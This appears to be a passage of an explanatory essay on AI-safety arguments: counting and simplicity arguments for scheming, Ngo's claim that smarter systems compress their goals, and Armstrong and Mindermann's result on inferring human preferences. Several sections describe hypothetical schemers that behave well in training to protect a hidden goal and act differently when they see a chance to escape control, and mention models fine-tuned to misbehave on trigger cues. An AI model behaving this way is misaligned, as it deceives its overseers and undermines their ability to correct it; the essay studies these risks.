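In one experiment, a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so a table that assigns one of those sums to every pair could be filled in 19,999^100,000,000 ways, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set fixed only 992 of the entries. Almost all the tables that agree with those entries give wrong answers for nearly all other pairs. Based on this count alone, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained this way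 do solve them.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, while ordinarily trained networks reached 98.5% accuracy. Training is therefore not equally likely to produce every function that fits the data.

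A count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

- If someone picks both endpoints at random on the circle, it is 1/3.
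- If someone picks a random distance from the centre along a radius and draws the chord at right angles there, it is 1/2.
- If someone picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally likely, but we have no reason to prefer one method unless we know how the chord was made. Similarly, counting goals, programs or parameter settings can give different chances of a friendly AI. The post's author compares this with biology in the discussion of the post. Most of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, but evolution often selects for legs.

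#### Weighted counts

Defenders of the argument replied that simpler functions should count for more. The experiments on random networks showed that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so a count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks will usually generalise. The addition example therefore refutes counting all functions equally, but not counting parameter settings.

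This reply keeps the counting argument but weights each goal by its simplicity. The number of harmful goals no longer matters by itself, because one simple goal can outweigh a huge number of complex ones. That may be why moving the coin in a few CoinRun training levels made agents much better at collecting it. Countless strange goals would also fit those levels, but most are more complex than "get the coin". One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites this result against the general claim that designers rarely get what they train for, but warns that the simplest goal that fits may still be the wrong one.

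Behaviour in training may not narrow down a schemer's goals in the same way. A model that aims for the end of a CoinRun level loses points when the coin is elsewhere, but a capable schemer would collect the coin in training whatever its goal was. The weighted count therefore supports concern about schemers only if models can already reason in this way, and it has to account for the resources that reasoning uses.

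#### Does simplicity count against scheming?

Belrose and Pope also reject the simplicity argument. They say that an overfitting network could use a very simple function outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should make networks overfit. This comparison is weak. A function that answers 992 addition problems correctly and gives the same answer to every other problem has to encode which problems are the exceptions, which makes it longer than the rule for addition.

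Their more direct evidence concerns the biases of real networks. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which may struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also favour functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes, but a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape control.

Both points make scheming harder to learn, but neither rules it out. Reasoning in text lets a model carry out a long chain of steps without a separate layer for each. And a cue that is small in the text can be prominent in the model's internal representations. Fine-tuned language models have learned to behave badly only when a prompt looked like code or mentioned fishing. But their training examples rewarded this change in behaviour, so these results don't show that a model would develop a hidden long-term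 goal on its own.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of the gap between this and Carlsmith's 25% comes from disagreement about how to reason when the biases of training are uncertain. If the counting argument provides even weak evidence, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight until researchers know that training selects against it; otherwise, there is little reason to expect schemers without direct evidence.

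### Do more intelligent systems compress their goals?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo has offered an argument that starts from intelligence instead of from the number of possible goals. He presents it as a case for plausibility and raises several objections himself. Its main steps are:

1. Intelligence involves finding patterns, so systems compress their representations of the world as they become more intelligent.
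2. The same pressure applies to their representations of goals.
3. The simplest goals add up the value of many small, separate things over a very wide area, without depending on how those things relate.
4. Highly intelligent systems may therefore come to want as many copies as possible of some small pattern that has no value to people.

A goal like "make more of this pattern everywhere" is simple because it needs no rules for how its parts interact and no complicated limits. Limiting it to one room would require a definition of a room, including what to do about doorways and partitions. Training rewards would normally push against such a goal. But if the system behaves well only to protect its long-term goal, its behaviour could stay the same while the goal becomes simpler.

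Ngo compares this with the way some philosophers simplify their moral views. They may start by valuing honesty, friendship and dignity, then decide that these matter only because they produce pleasure. Some conclude that the best use of matter is whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. The comparison makes the process easier to imagine, but a philosopher's stated theory may have little influence on what they do, and other philosophers reject this theory because it leaves out things they value.

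#### Compressing the description or changing the goal

A compressed representation doesn't imply a simple goal. Let f be the function that turns observations into concepts, and let U be the function that assigns a value to those concepts. The system's goal, as a function of what it observes, is

U(f(observation))

Intelligence may lead to a compact representation f, in which a few concepts summarise each situation. The utility function U can still depend on thousands of concepts and on how they combine. For example, a music expert can describe a symphony more briefly than a beginner can, but may have more complicated preferences about symphonies.

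A goal can also get a shorter description without changing. Suppose a robot has to stop at floors 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 of a 15-storey building. Once it understands multiplication, it can store the goal as "stop at multiples of three" and still behave the same way on every floor. If someone then adds three more storeys, the robot would pass floor 18 under the old list but stop there under the new rule. The compression was lossless for the original building, but it added a stop that the original goal had either left open or ruled out.

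A system could keep its goal exactly by using a few more bits to record the old limits. But sometimes its new understanding leaves the old goal unclear, which makes the disagreement over Ngo's argument difficult to resolve. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the Earth has to choose a new aim after learning that the Earth is round. Similarly, a system with a goal involving air has to decide how far the proportions of gases can vary once it learns that air is a mixture. Ngo expects a system to resolve such cases in favour of simpler concepts, while critics expect it to choose the closest match to what it wanted before, even if that takes more bits.

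The evidence from Conklin and colleagues that better language models tend to compress more concerns the representation of each input, not goals.

The mouse experiments fit the objection better than the conclusion. The policy grew more complex as the mouse learned to find the cheese, and the mouse's goal did not visibly change when the policy later became simpler. But we can't infer from a small network in a grid how a highly intelligent system would revise its goals.

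More intelligence also makes new goals possible. People, for example, want many things that dogs can't represent. A system with plenty of storage also has little need to discard useful detail. Chemists know that physics explains chemical reactions, but they still remember facts about individual substances because deriving them each time would be too slow. Ngo accepts this point and suggests that intelligence may make representations more systematic, with simple principles at the top and details below them, instead of shortening them all. A goal could then stay complex if it depended on the details.

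### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Simplicity may be less useful than it seems for working out what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward that the person is trying to obtain, which it could then help them obtain. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system also has to infer how they turn what they want into actions.

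Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a value between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy π, which gives the person's action in each situation. The two have to satisfy

p(R) = π

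"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Even knowing what someone would do in every situation therefore isn't enough to determine what they want. The paper also applies an earlier result showing that, for any policy, some possible reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

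#### Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening

Suppose Ann eats fruit in the morning, when she is rested, and cake in the evening, when she is tired. A friend might conclude that she wants to eat fruit but gives in to temptation when tired. Other explanations fit her behaviour just as well. The table shows five of them, and what an assistant maximising the inferred reward would serve her in each case.

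| Inferred reward | Inferred planner | What the assistant serves |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 1, cake 0 | Chooses the best option when rested, and cake when tired | Fruit all day |
| Always 0 | Chooses fruit in the morning and cake in the evening, whatever the reward | Anything |
| 1 for what Ann does, 0 for anything else | Always chooses the best option | Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening |
| −1 for what Ann does, 0 for anything else | Always chooses the worst option | Cake in the morning, fruit in the evening |
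| Fruit −1, cake 0 | Chooses the worst option when rested, and cake when tired | Cake all day |

The middle three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. The last reverses the friend's explanation by putting a minus sign on the reward and making the planner reverse it again. In general, if a pair (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where

−p(R) = p(−R)

More observations of Ann won't help, because all five pairs make the same prediction in every situation.

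#### Why the shortest description doesn't help

One would normally choose the simplest of these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this fails too if the description language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as "choose the option with the highest reward", "ignore the reward" and "reverse the sign".

Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. A degenerate pair consists of that description plus a short instruction, so it is nearly as short as any fitting pair can be. Suppose the shortest description of Ann's complete policy takes a million bits and the instruction takes 100. The degenerate pair then takes 1,000,100 bits. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as long as the pair it reverses.

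The proof shows that degenerate pairs are among the simplest available, but not that the pair a friend would find reasonable is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, for qualitative reasons. A reasonable pair has to specify the strength of each human bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also vary between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions, so a pair that matches one person's judgement has to include details that the behaviour doesn't determine.

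#### What normative assumptions add

To choose a reasonable pair, a system needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the system can't derive them from behaviour alone. In Ann's case, it would be enough to assume that she prefers one food to the other all day and that she chooses what she prefers when rested. Together, these assumptions imply that she wants fruit.

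Someone else might assume that Ann values cake as an evening treat. Her evening choice would then be a preference to respect, and an assistant that always served fruit would override it. Asking Ann could help, but her answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires a further assumption that she answers sincerely and knows what she wants.

People make such assumptions so readily that they hardly notice them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because their judgements about one another often agree. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes attributing preferences to someone as a stance people take to find out what would satisfy that person. Explaining behaviour to predict it is a different aim, and all five accounts of Ann serve it equally well.

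#### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics have replied that a similar construction can be made for physics. One can divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws in many ways, including a degenerate one in which the universe starts empty and a single law lists everything that happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The critics also point out that the reasonable account of a person, though complicated, could still be the shortest one if preferences and biases really do produce the person's behaviour.

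This reply weakens the conjecture that reasonable pairs are longer, but not the result about reversed pairs. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, a pair with the opposite reward is almost as short, so a system that chose by length alone would have at best a slight reason to serve Ann fruit instead of cake. A physicist can often ignore a similar ambiguity because two descriptions that predict the same events are equally useful for prediction, but an assistant can't ignore it because it will act on the reward.

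A designer could rule out the reversed pair with one extra bit, by requiring that people usually act for their own good. But this requirement is a normative assumption, and other unreasonable pairs could still satisfy it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions and enough data will rule those out too.

The theorem concerns what a system can infer about people. It doesn't imply that training will give an AI a harmful goal, but it does limit what pretraining can achieve by itself. A language model learns from its training text how people usually tell preferences from mistakes, so it may already represent many of the assumptions needed to interpret Ann's behaviour. Designers still have to get the model to use its concept of what Ann wants, rather than another concept that predicts her choices equally well.
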